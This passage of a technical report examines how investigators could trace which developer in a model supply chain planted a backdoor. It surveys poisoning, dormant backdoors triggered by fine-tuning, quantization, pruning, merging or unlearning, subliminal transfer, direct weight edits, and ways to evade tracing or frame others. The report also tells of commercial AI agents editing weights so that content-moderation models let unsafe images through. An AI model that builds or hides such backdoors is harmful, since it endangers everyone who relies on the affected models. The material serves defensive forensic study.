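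The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers supplied the base model and a complete list of fine-tuning tasks, left no model out of the tree, and excluded merges. E doesn't know the tasks or all the models, and its chain contains a merge. Weights are much better evidence when available. On the same trees, the distances between weights recovered every link, but not its direction.

### Testing one suspected ancestor from outputs

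An investigator who already suspects a particular ancestor has a simpler problem. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025) measure how often two models predict the same next token. They conclude that one came from the other only if the rate of agreement is higher than with any of a set of unrelated control models. When Li and colleagues ran this test on their 176 models, it found 146 of 160 true relationships and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. *Stemma* (2026) also tests a suspect model using only its responses, but assumes that the provider has not adapted the model to evade the test.

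Similar outputs can be misleading, because two models trained separately on similar data may behave more alike than a model and its own descendant. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, instead look for traces of the order in which a model saw its training data. Language models tend to remember later examples better than earlier ones. The test statistic is

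$$\phi = \rho_s\big(\{\log \mu(x_i)\},\, \{t_i\}\big)$$

where μ(x_i) is the probability that the suspect model gives to training example x_i, t_i is the example's position in the original training run, and ρ_s is the rank correlation between the two. If the developer shuffled the data randomly, an unrelated model has no reason to favour the later examples. The test can therefore state exactly how likely a correlation that strong would be by chance.

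Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance of such a strong correlation arising by coincidence was about one in 100 million or lower. They could even recognise a model from a few hundred tokens of its text, but only by repeating the last part of the original training with the data in different orders.

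A could use this test to show that D's model depends on A's training run, provided A kept its training data in the order it was used. Others could run the test only if A shared that data. A positive result would not prove that D's model inherited A's weights, because a model trained on the outputs of A's model would also depend on that run.

### Fingerprints and false claims of ownership

A developer can also prepare for such disputes by recording a fingerprint, an odd prompt to which the model and its descendants give the same distinctive response. In *RAFP*, Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025) search for fingerprints among very unlikely strings of tokens, because ordinary fine-tuning tends not to change a model's responses to them. The developer publishes a hash of each prompt and response before releasing the model, and reveals the originals only when it needs to prove that another model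 descends from its own.

In tests on four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, an average of at least 92% of the fingerprints still worked after fine-tuning. On each of nine public descendants of Llama 2 7B, between 20% and 100% worked. None worked on five unrelated models.

The weakness of this scheme is front-running, in which somebody plants a fingerprint in a model they did not make. The false claimant posts a prompt and response on the web and publishes the hash before the developer collects its training data. If the model learns the pair, the claimant has an older hash than the real developer and appears to own the model. Tsai and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning a model on one such pair until it gave the response reliably, which took relatively few repetitions even for a fingerprint of 54 tokens. They recommend longer fingerprints and stricter removal of duplicates from training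 data.

Front-running is a form of data poisoning, so an early hash may show only that somebody influenced the training data. A developer has better evidence if it kept checkpoints from the training run or a record of the order of the training examples, because somebody who only planted text would have neither.

### Which links E could recover

E has D's weights, so it could probably identify A's model as the base. E would first have to convert D's compressed file to an ordinary weight format, but the compression should not prevent identification. Models that Thakur and Khoury quantized to 8 or 6 bits still scored 0.999 against the originals. If A's model is popular, E could use other people's fine-tunes of it to confirm that A's came first.

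Establishing the link between C and D depends on whether C published its full-precision model. If it did, E should find that it closely matches D's, and it would be clear that C's model came first because compression discards detail that D could not have restored. But E might not be able to tell whether D also changed the model, because the much larger effect of compression could hide a short fine-tuning run. On *Spanner*'s scale, where unrelated models are about 1.57 apart, 4-bit quantization moved a model by 0.258, while 100 steps of fine-tuning moved one by 0.018.

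B's model is available only if B published it or agrees to share it. These methods can only arrange the models an investigator has, so without B's model, E might conclude that C started directly from A's release.

The adapter that C merged in is the hardest part of the chain to trace. Li and colleagues tested their method on merged pairs of models from the same family. With one witness, it correctly placed the merged model below the shared base about 96% of the time, but it does not identify which models were merged. Unless C kept the adapter or names its source, E may never learn that the adapter's author was involved.

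## Does the version where a backdoor first appears show who inserted it?

Once E has the other parties' versions and knows the trigger, it can compare the files and test the versions in order. The obvious suspect is whoever made the first one that responds. Programmers often find the change that introduced a bug the same way. If the trigger has no effect on the models from A, B and C but makes D's model leak passwords 95% of the time, D looks guilty.

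This reasoning works well for backdoors that are active as soon as somebody inserts them, as many are. But researchers have also built dormant backdoors, which do nothing until a later step, such as fine-tuning or compression, activates them. If A inserted one of these, D's file could be the first to misbehave.

### When comparing the files is enough

The procedure works best when somebody has tampered only with the chat template, as in the attack Fogel and colleagues studied. If D did this, its template would differ from C's, but its weights would match an honest compression of C's model. The GGUF format stores both in one file, so E would have to extract the template before comparing it. Without C's copy, E could compare D's template with those in other files of the same model. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 GGUF repositories, so nearly every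 repository must share its template with others.

The malicious lines in a template resemble the ones that format tool calls, so an unusual template isn't proof of a backdoor. To establish what caused the models' behavior, Fogel's group ran each model with the original and altered templates, with and without the trigger phrase. Adding only the trigger or only the altered template changed the models' factual accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Accuracy collapsed only when both were present, and in a similar test the models inserted the attacker's web address only under that same condition.

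E could run the same four tests on its agent. If the agent leaks only when both the trigger and D's template are present, the template caused the leak. In that case, the first version with the added lines shows the stage at which the backdoor was inserted, although an intruder with D's password could have made that version.

### What each party changed in the weights

Weights are harder to compare because fine-tuning can change billions of them slightly. *Watch the Weights*, by Ziqian Zhong and Aditi Raghunathan, presents a way to pick out the changes that matter. For selected matrices in each layer, the method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and splits the weight difference into simpler parts:

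$$\Delta W = W_{\mathrm{post}} - W_{\mathrm{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into parts. Each part responds to one input direction, v_i, and pushes the output in one direction, u_i, with strength σ_i. The strongest parts should reflect what the model learned during fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer.

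They then measure how closely the model's activations line up with each direction. Ordinary conversations set the normal range. The monitor flags any input outside that range, then widens the range to include it. With t directions, the false-positive rate after n − 1 ordinary inputs is at most about 2t/n, so false alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more traffic.

The researchers tried this on models whose backdoor made them comply with harmful requests. The monitor needed no examples of the trigger. In eight of nine setups, it flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the other setup, it flagged 67% of triggered conversations, which the researchers attribute to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" being common in the ordinary conversations.

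An investigator could apply the method to each step in the chain. The difference between A's model and B's, for example, contains only B's changes. If E's logged session stood out against just one of these differences, that stage would deserve a closer look. But Zhong and Raghunathan did not test the method on a chain of developers.

The method also needs the earlier weights. When the researchers analysed a fine-tuned model's weights without the base model, detection was perfect for some models and close to guessing for others. An auditor can use the method to find a backdoor before an incident only if someone happens to use the trigger in the traffic. It is better at revealing common behaviours. Using a million ordinary conversations, the researchers found that OLMo, Qwen and Llama models had all learned to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and they confirmed that OLMo's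 published training data contained such prompts.

For a dormant backdoor, the weight difference might point to the wrong party or to nobody. If A hid the backdoor and B activated it with ordinary fine-tuning, B's changes would be ones any honest developer might make. None of the nine setups included such a case.

### Backdoors that a later step activates

*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) describes models built to behave normally until somebody fine-tuned them on harmless data. The fine-tuning itself was the trigger, so the models then misbehaved even on prompts without a trigger phrase. One tampered version of Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, inserted an advertising phrase into 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning and 65.3% after fine-tuning on public mathematics problems. An untampered version stayed at 0%.

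In a version test, A's model would produce almost no adverts and B's would produce many. B would look guilty, but a search of B's training data would find nothing to explain the adverts. Image models have the same problem. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) report attack success rates of up to 97% after clean fine-tuning. Several earlier attacks often failed, with success rates of 1% to 3%, when the later developer updated every layer of the model.

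Compressing a model through quantization can also activate a backdoor. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) tested models that translate military messages from English to Ukrainian. At full precision, the tampered models never confused friend and foe in the tests. After quantization, they did so up to 85% of the time, for example by reporting an enemy as an ally.

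This is possible because quantization rounds many different weights to the same stored value. Two full-precision models, M and M′, can behave differently and still satisfy

$$Q(M) = Q(M')$$

where Q is the quantization method. A model that looks harmless can therefore compress to exactly the same file as an openly malicious one. If E had only D's compressed file, it couldn't tell which of the two D had started from.

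Pruning saves memory or computation by setting a model's less important weights to zero. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) prepared a version of Qwen2.5-7B that included the word "McDonald's" in 0.1% of its answers before pruning. After a standard tool pruned half of the weights, the word appeared in 99.5% of answers.

In another version, pruning raised compliance with harmful requests from 9.3% to 93%. Restoring the small set of weights that had suppressed the behaviour lowered the rate to 14%. This is good evidence that the published file already contained both the behaviour and the means of hiding it. But finding the right weights required information from the pre-attack model, which an investigator may not have.

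*Silent Until Sparse* (Guo, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for image models, with average success rates below 5% before pruning and above 95% afterwards. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) finds that low-rank compression, which replaces a weight matrix with a simpler approximation, can also activate a backdoor.

Deleting training data can also activate a dormant backdoor. Developers use machine unlearning to remove the influence of particular examples from a finished model, often to meet a privacy request. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor in image classifiers that stays dormant after training and becomes active when the developer deletes some of the attacker's own examples at the attacker's request. The developer contributes only by honouring that request. A log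 of deletion requests might identify a suspect, but the developer may have erased the examples an investigator would want to see.

A working backdoor can also first appear when models are merged. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents MergeBackdoor, which divides a backdoor among several models. Before merging, the attack worked no better than random guessing on any of them, and detectors found nothing unusual. After merging, the success rate was close to 100%. C could therefore have checked every part carefully and still produced the first version with a working backdoor. The attack in *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) needs only one malicious model, which passes its backdoor to whatever model the victim merges it with.

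### Repeating the step on a clean model

Investigators can check for a dormant backdoor by repeating the later step. Suppose D compressed A's release directly. The investigators would need D's compression script and a model similar to A's that they have good reason to trust. They would measure the attack success rate of A's model and the trusted model before and after running D's script on each. They would also compress A's model with standard software that D had no chance to alter.

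The percentages below are invented to illustrate the test.

| What happened | Substitute, uncompressed | A's model, uncompressed | Substitute, D's script | A's model, D's script | A's model, standard software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A inserted an active backdoor | 2% | 95% | 2% | 94% | 94% |
| D inserted a backdoor while compressing | 2% | 2% | 95% | 95% | 2% |
| A inserted a dormant backdoor and D compressed the model normally | 2% | 3% | 2% | 95% | 95% |
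| A and D each supplied part of a backdoor | 2% | 3% | 4% | 95% | 3% |

A simple version test compares only A's uncompressed model with D's result. This is enough to find A's backdoor if it was active from the start. In each of the other cases, the rate jumps from 2% or 3% to 95%, which makes D look responsible.

If D acted alone, D's script will also corrupt the clean substitute. Compressing A's model with the standard software shows whether D activated the backdoor innocently. If the standard software also activates it, anyone who compressed A's model would have had the same result. If only D's script activates it, D must have supplied something too, knowingly or not.

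The first four measurements form a two-by-two test, and a short calculation gives the part of the effect that depends on both A and D:

$$I = r_{AD} - r_A - r_D + r_0$$

Here r₀ is the success rate for the uncompressed substitute, r_A is the rate for A's uncompressed model, r_D is the rate for the substitute after D's script, and r_AD is the rate for A's model after D's script. In the invented example, I is close to zero when A or D acted alone and at least 90 percentage points when the backdoor needed both.

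The groups led by Gloaguen and Egashira tested clean models as well as tampered ones, so the same calculation works on their results. "Harmful requests" means the share of harmful requests that the model complied with. The pruning removed half of the weights with a method called Wanda.

| Model, later step and behaviour | Clean, before | Tampered, before | Clean, after | Tampered, after | I, in points |
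|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, fine-tuned on mathematics: adverts | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 65.3% | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned on medical questions: harmful requests | 4.4% | 3.1% | 22.5% | 92.1% | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned on code: harmful requests | 4.4% | 3.1% | 42.7% | 89.9% | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pruned: harmful requests | 7.7% | 9.3% | 22.0% | 93.0% | 69.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B, pruned: harmful requests | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 80.7% | 77.0 |
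| Qwen2.5 7B, pruned: "McDonald's" | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 99.4 |

Comparing against the clean models matters most for harmful requests. Fine-tuning on code raised the clean Llama model's compliance from 4.4% to 42.7%. An investigator who tested only the tampered model would see a rise from 3.1% to 89.9% and might blame A for all of it, although the fine-tuning could have caused almost half. The adverts are easier to interpret because the clean model never produced them.

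### Choosing the substitute and matching the settings

These researchers had an advantage over most investigators because they could use their own starting model as the clean comparison. If A modified someone else's open-weight model, investigators could use the original release in the same way. But if A trained its model from scratch, there may be no untampered copy. A's earlier checkpoints might help if A had not already inserted the backdoor when it saved them.

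If the investigators have to use another developer's model in place of A's, it might react differently to the same step. After the same pruning, the clean Qwen, Llama and OLMo models that Egashira's group tested complied with 22.0%, 16.3% and 3.7% of harmful requests. Normal variation between models could therefore explain a ten-point difference between A's model and a substitute, but a 70-point difference would be hard to explain this way.

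Investigators also have to match the original step closely when they repeat it. The tampered Phi-2 produced adverts in 65.3% of answers after fine-tuning on mathematics, but in only 0.6% after fine-tuning on general instructions. In the "McDonald's" test, a tampered Llama model used the word in 98.8% of answers after one form of pruning and 4.7% after another. Dardini and colleagues found that backdoors also survived some quantization methods better than others. If investigators repeat D's work with different settings and see no backdoor, A may still have inserted one.

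B's fine-tuning would be harder to repeat than D's compression, because it takes more computing power and requires B's training data, which B might refuse to share. For the unlearning attack, investigators would also need the deleted examples.

For classifiers, mathematics can sometimes rule out activation without repeating the step. Evans and Tanner prove that a change in the weights can turn a correct answer into a wrong one only if

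$$\gamma(x;\theta) \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\; L_\theta\, \lVert \hat\theta - \theta \rVert_2$$

Here θ is the original weights and θ̂ is the changed weights. The margin, γ, is the gap between the model's score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class on input x. L_θ limits how quickly the scores can change as the weights change. If honest compression could not have moved the weights far enough to satisfy this condition, it could not have caused the error, and D's file must contain some other change. The bound covers many kinds of network but is imprecise, so it will often fail to rule compression out. Rerunning the compression is a more direct test when the files are available.

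C could test a merge by replacing one part at a time. It could merge B's model with a harmless adapter, then merge the suspect adapter with a clean model of the same design. A malicious part of the kind that Yuan and colleagues studied should pass on its backdoor regardless of the other part. With MergeBackdoor, the backdoor should disappear whenever C replaces one of the necessary parts.

If a backdoor appears only after D compresses the model, D may be entirely innocent, because an attacker can expect somebody to compress a popular model. In a merge, two parts that produce a backdoor only when combined are more likely to come from one person, or from people working together, although C could still have merged them innocently.

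If the tests point to A's release, the type of dormant backdoor may narrow the list of suspects. In the fine-tuning, quantization and pruning experiments, the attacker controlled the model's weights before publishing them, which somebody who only planted poisoned web pages could not have done. But the unlearning attack only requires the attacker to contribute training data and later ask for its deletion.

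### Backdoors inherited from a teacher

A version test follows a model's weights from parent to child, so it leaves out any teacher model whose outputs were used as training data. The teacher may have passed on a backdoor even through examples that look harmless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that student models trained on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls came to prefer owls too. They called this subliminal learning because the numbers didn't refer to owls.

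In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that a backdoor can spread in the same way. They fine-tuned a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student model on number sequences the teacher generated. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of those with male names. It also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names that were not in the teacher's training data. An investigator who searched the student's training data for names or French text would find only numbers.

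Investigators cannot rule out a teacher model just because its base differs from the student's, although a different base makes subliminal learning less likely. In the original study, the owl preference did not pass between models with different bases. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that did not share starting weights, training data or architecture.

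Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depended on the adapter's size and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* concludes that the effect does not require adapters. Its experiments used base models rather than chat models, which may partly explain the difference.

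Nief's group also found that changing the student's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, could hide an inherited trait. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. Investigators should therefore test a distilled model with the system prompt its developer used in training, or they may miss what it inherited.

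The student's weights may help if the developer no longer has the distillation data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify inherited traits directly from the changes in a student's adapter. This could show which traits the student acquired, but an investigator would still have to find out which teacher they came from.

A backdoor can also pass through a more ordinary form of distillation, in which the teacher answers normal prompts, without leaving obvious evidence in the data. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) studied triggers made of several common words. The full combination rarely appeared in the distillation data, but examples containing just one of the words passed on much of the backdoor. A search for the complete trigger could miss most of the examples that transferred it.

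### Did the student need the teacher?

Finding the same backdoor in a teacher and a student does not prove that the student inherited it. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, tested this by training students with and without the suspect teacher. Their backdoored teachers refused requests that contained the string "tq". Each teacher answered 3,000 prompts, 150 of which included the string, and a smaller student learned from the answers. Other students trained on the same prompts without a teacher, using human answers to the ordinary prompts and refusals that the researchers supplied for the other 150.

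They scored each model by how specifically it responded to the trigger:

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

where A is the share of prompts the model refused when they contained "tq", and C₁ to C₆ are the shares it refused when they contained six other two-letter strings. A score near 1 means that the model refused almost only in response to the real trigger.

| Student, with the trigger at the end of the prompt | Score with the teacher | Score without the teacher |
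|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 0.805 | 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.513 | 0.013 |

The Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well from the 150 poisoned examples alone, and only the Qwen student needed the teacher. A version test would still suggest that all three had inherited the backdoor. When the trigger appeared at random positions, however, the Gemma students scored 0.537 with the teacher and 0.098 without it.

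A clean substitute is harder to define here than it was for compression. The students trained without a teacher still saw 150 refusals, because the researchers had added them to the training examples. A clean teacher would presumably have answered those prompts normally, so its students would have had no refusals to learn from. The comparison shows that the examples alone were enough to create the backdoor in two of the three families, but a malicious teacher that wrote those examples could still be responsible. To judge the teacher's responsibility, an investigator would also need to give the same prompts to a clean teacher and train a student on its answers.

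The experiment also shows how a version test can miss a backdoor. Gemma teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in a prompt, but their students responded only when it came at the end. Testing with an approximate trigger can also mislead investigators. When the trigger came at the end, Qwen teachers refused 99% of prompts with the wrong two-letter strings, while their students refused 44%. Investigators should try several positions and wordings before concluding that a version has no backdoor.

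### Can a model reveal when it learned something?

If a model kept some trace of when it learned a behaviour, investigators might be able to date a backdoor without having every earlier version. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found such a trace for factual information. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on six similar datasets about named entities, one after another, and then averaged the model's activations for test examples corresponding to each dataset. The six averages, plotted in two dimensions, lay along a straight line in the order of training.

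A simple classifier that read the model's activations could tell entities learned early from those learned late about 90% of the time, including entities the classifier had not been trained on. After further fine-tuning, the model could identify the stage at which it had learned about an entity left out of that fine-tuning, with about 80% accuracy. Differences in the model's confidence or the size of its activations did not seem to explain the results.

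The method would need considerable development before E could use it on a password leak. The experiment tested whether facts could be dated, not backdoors, and it used six deliberately similar datasets. A's web text and B's programming examples are very different, so a classifier trained to separate them might detect the subject rather than the date. Investigators would also need examples known to have been learned at each stage, and only A and B may be able to supply them. Even an accurate date might not identify who planted a dormant backdoor, because the behaviour could depend on changes from more than one stage.

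## Do the methods hold when the attacker expects an investigation?

The attackers in most of these experiments wanted a backdoor that worked and that nobody noticed in advance, but they didn't try to mislead anyone who later looked for its source. Shan et al. and Gao et al. also tested their methods against attackers who knew how the search worked, and both methods did well. But those attackers could change only some of the training data, whereas A, B, C and D each control a whole stage.

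### Attackers who can only change the data

Shan's group assumed an unusually well-informed attacker who could read the whole training set and knew how the developer would train the model and how the investigator would compute the gradients. The group tried several countermeasures on seven of its attacks. One made the gradients of poisoned examples look more like those of clean ones. Another added harmless examples to blur the boundary between the two, and a third split the poisoned examples into separate groups. The table compares the original attack with the strongest version of each countermeasure that still let the attack work.

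| Countermeasure | Attack | Attack success rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising the poison | Trojan, on faces | 99.5% → 28.3% | 99.5% → 95.9% | 98.9% → 96.7% |
| Disguising the poison | Bullseye Polytope, on CIFAR-10 | 86.1% → 8.7% | 98.4% → 95.9% | 96.8% → 95.1% |
| Adding harmless examples | Trojan, on faces | 99.8% → 21.0% | 99.8% → 94.1% | 99.9% → 98.7% |
| Adding harmless examples | Bullseye Polytope, on CIFAR-10 | 86.1% → 13.1% | 98.4% → 94.3% | 96.8% → 96.6% |
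| Splitting the poison | Trojan, on faces | 99.8% → 97.1% | 99.8% → 97.3% | 99.9% → 96.9% |

Disguising the poison weakened the attack far more than it hindered the investigation, and a slightly better disguise stopped the attack from working. This makes sense because the model learns the backdoor from the same gradients that reveal the poison. Splitting the poison left the attack almost intact but barely hindered the search. The researchers think that examples teaching the same trigger and the same wrong label end up close together whatever the attacker does.

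Two other countermeasures were no more effective. A trigger that worked only on certain images lowered precision and recall by less than 4%. When the attacker combined two triggers in one input, precision and recall both stayed above 98.4%. The group also let the attacker poison up to half of the training data, the most its threat model allows. It reports precision above 95% and recall above 92% with every countermeasure.

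The paper's overview gives the largest loss of precision or recall as under 4%, but the table shows that precision fell by 5.7 percentage points when the attacker added harmless examples to the Trojan attack. Out of every 1,000 examples flagged, about 59 would then be innocent, up from two. A developer that only wanted to clean its dataset could accept that, but a small supplier whose few contributions were among the 59 would have more reason to object.

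Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer, their method for code-completion models, against two attacks designed to evade it. CodeTracer missed 5% of the poisoned files when the attack made them harder for its search to retrieve, and 2% when the attack tried to mislead the language model that judges each file. It had missed at most 3% in the ordinary tests. RAGForensics, a tracing method designed for systems that look up documents, missed 51% and 47% in the same two tests.

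CodeTracer also worked when the dangerous code was split into pieces that each looked harmless. It missed 2% of the poisoned files, compared with 41% for the method from Shan's group. However, the adaptive tests covered only one type of flaw, and the results list only missed files, so they don't show whether more innocent files were flagged.

### When the suspect holds the evidence

Both groups gave the investigator the complete training set. Shan's group also assumed that the attacker could not alter the rest of the training process or the finished weights, and Gao's group assumed that the model was clean before fine-tuning. These assumptions are reasonable if the attacker is one of B's data suppliers, but they fail if the attacker is B itself.

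B could say that it had deleted its data, or remove the poison from its dataset before handing it over. CodeTracer would probably still return a list of files from the cleaned dataset, because it flags some careless security flaws along with the malicious ones. That list might turn the investigation toward programmers who had only been careless.

Investigators could guard against this by fine-tuning a fresh model on the dataset B provides. If the backdoor does not appear, either the dataset is incomplete or the cause lies outside it. They would need to repeat the run several times, because Boisvert's group found that a difference of a few poisoned examples can decide whether a backdoor forms. A simpler way to expose a substitution would be to deposit a hash of the dataset with an outsider before training.

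### Backdoors without any poisoned data

B might not have used poisoned data. Two papers from November 2026 show how little an attacker with access to the weights needs to change.

Zeng and colleagues call their technique Lazarus. In an 8-billion-parameter model built for command-line work, they altered seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer, using 23 recorded sessions as examples. The model then predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test sessions that contained the trigger, and in none of the ordinary ones. They trained only the edited weights, for a few hundred steps, and changed no other file. An AI coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.5, found the central idea by itself in February 2026.

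The attack succeeded on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model only 51% of the time with 23 sessions and 83.7% with about 2,400, although the abstract describes that model as equally vulnerable. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the edit. Two edited Qwen models each completed 37 of 88 command-line tasks, while the original completed 41, a gap that could easily be chance. The researchers measured the success rates by checking what the model would write next in recorded sessions, and they acknowledge that a freely acting agent might behave differently.

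In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had commercial AI agents carry out the whole attack. The agents, running Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, edited the weights of five models that interpret images. Three of the models screen images for harmful content, and after the edits they passed unsafe images carrying a faint trigger 93% to 100% of the time. The other two, which read text in images, gave the attacker's answer 78% to 100% of the time.

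The agents changed as little as 0.0003% of a model's weights, and each model cost less than $30 in usage fees. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. A safety filter stopped one run before it produced a usable model.

These results widen the list of suspects. In the five-party example, investigators could no longer reasonably clear D on the grounds that compressing a model takes no training data, little computing power and not much expertise. But an attacker who uses a commercial agent sends every request to the company that runs it, and that company may have kept a log.

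### What an edit leaves behind

Edits of this kind are small, but the changed weights can look unusual. Zeng's automatic detector relies mainly on the size and alignment of weights in the model's last layer, and it wrongly flagged almost one in ten clean models. The researchers also had two AI systems audit 114 edited models and 103 clean ones. Each auditor could inspect and run a model but had no original to compare it with.

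| Auditor | Edited models judged edited | Edited models judged clean | Clean models judged edited | Clean models judged clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

In the remaining cases, the auditor reached no decision or the audit failed. Astra almost never reached a decision on a clean model, so the lack of one is very weak evidence about whether a model was edited. Opus 5.5 cleared most clean models, but it also cleared two in five of the edited ones. A positive finding from either auditor is much stronger evidence than a flag from the automatic detector, although Astra's false-positive rate is based on only one wrongly flagged model and Opus 5.5's on two.

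Dabholkar and colleagues' auditing agent could read the weights but not run the model. It flagged every edited model and no clean ones, but their attack results cover only seven edited models. The contrast with Zeng's audits suggests that detection depends heavily on the kind of edit. Zeng and colleagues caution that they tested their automatic detector only on the kind of edits they had made themselves. The proofs about undetectable backdoors imply that an attacker might also leave less evidence.

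Compression can expose an edit by accident. When Dabholkar and colleagues quantized their edited models, some kept the backdoor and otherwise worked normally, while others lost it and became useless. At 8 bits, the edited versions of one moderation model agreed with the unedited version on no more than 5% of ordinary images, although the unedited version still worked at that precision. If D had received such a model, D might have noticed a problem before anybody found the trigger.

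The best check is to compare the model's weights with those of the version it came from. In *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Help Net Security journalist Anamarija Pogorelec (2026) reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, considers this comparison necessary for reliable detection and thinks no scan can prove a model safe. Pogorelec also reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique. According to Microsoft's guidance, ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while an implanted backdoor tends to make large changes to a few of them.

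This comparison can also help with attribution. If the unusual change is missing from the file C received but present in the file C passed on, it was made while C had the model. An attacker who edits the weights directly leaves no poisoned examples for investigators to find, but the edit may identify the stage more precisely. If the developers before and after C kept these files, C could not secretly replace them. The comparison works best with files from immediately before and after the stage, because D's compression could hide a small edit. It would also need to allow for dormant backdoors.

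### Evidence that points to the wrong party

An attacker may try to shift blame to somebody else, which is called a false flag. In a model investigation, a false flag could begin with the report of a bad output.

Gao and colleagues assume that users report honestly. Shan and colleagues expect that an attacker would find it difficult to engineer a misclassification that leads the search to an innocent supplier, because the attacker would need access to the training data and would have to fool the model and steer the search at the same time. They left the question to future work.

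Misleading CodeTracer might be easier. It compares the reported code with the training files, so a dishonest user who knew that a supplier had published a careless security flaw could invent a completion containing the same flaw. The developer should first run the reported prompt on its own saved copy of the model. One attempt would not be enough, because backdoors can be unreliable. The weakest attack in Gao's tests succeeded 17% of the time. At that rate, 25 attempts would all miss the bad completion only about 1% of the time.

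Reproducing the output rules out an invented report, but the developer could still trace the backdoor to the wrong supplier if someone has tampered with the scores used to rank training examples. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) studied this problem for influence functions in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*. An influence score depends on the model's weights as well as on the training data, so two models with nearly the same accuracy can rank the same training examples differently. Whoever trains the model therefore has some choice over the ranking.

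Yadav and colleagues kept the training data fixed and calculated the influence scores honestly, but manipulated the training. For each of 50 randomly chosen examples, they tried to produce a model in which that example ranked first for influence, while losing no more than three percentage points of accuracy. They succeeded for 64% of the examples on CIFAR-10, 88% on a set of pet photographs and 74% on Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects. Simply giving the chosen example more weight in training never worked under the same conditions.

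They also prove that some examples have scores that no choice of model can change. This gives limited reassurance to a supplier that doesn't know whether its own examples are among them.

The experiments used simple linear classifiers, and the scores measured an example's value across a whole test set, so the results don't show that B could frame a supplier for a language model's password leak as easily. Still, the work identifies a conflict of interest that earlier tests of influence functions did not cover. The party that trains the model can change the scores of everyone who supplied data to it, whereas a participant in the federated learning attack by Gao, Hui and colleagues inflated its own credit.

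Yadav and colleagues show that an auditor could detect invented influence scores by checking whether they have the mathematical structure of real ones. But they note that an auditor cannot detect manipulated training without access to the training process or its logs. An investigator who suspects B should therefore compute the scores on a model that somebody else has trained from B's data. Better still, the investigator could remove the accused supplier's examples, train again and see whether the backdoor disappears, because tampered scores cannot change that result.

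### Which evidence is hard to plant

Some evidence is very easy to plant. Anyone can write a trigger in a particular language or mention a rival company in it, so the wording of a backdoor is poor evidence of who wrote it. Anyone can also name the wrong base model on a model card, and somebody put a false date on a Git commit during the Miasma campaign.

The server that received E's passwords is a better lead, since a thief needs access to whatever was stolen. But someone whose only aim was to damage a competitor could send the passwords to the competitor's server. Accounts and signatures are harder to fake, although attackers can steal the credentials. Cryptographic backdoors that only a key holder can trigger have the same weakness, because an intruder who had the key could leave a copy on an innocent party's machine.

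Planting consistent evidence is harder in places that other people control. Suppose developer C edits the weights it received from developer B and wants B to take the blame. C has to produce a copy of B's model that already contains the edit. If B published its model, anyone can compare the public file with C's copy and see the difference. If B sent the model privately, B and C hold the only copies, and each can accuse the other of altering theirs. B's signature on the file, or a hash that both gave to a third party at the handover, would show which version C received.

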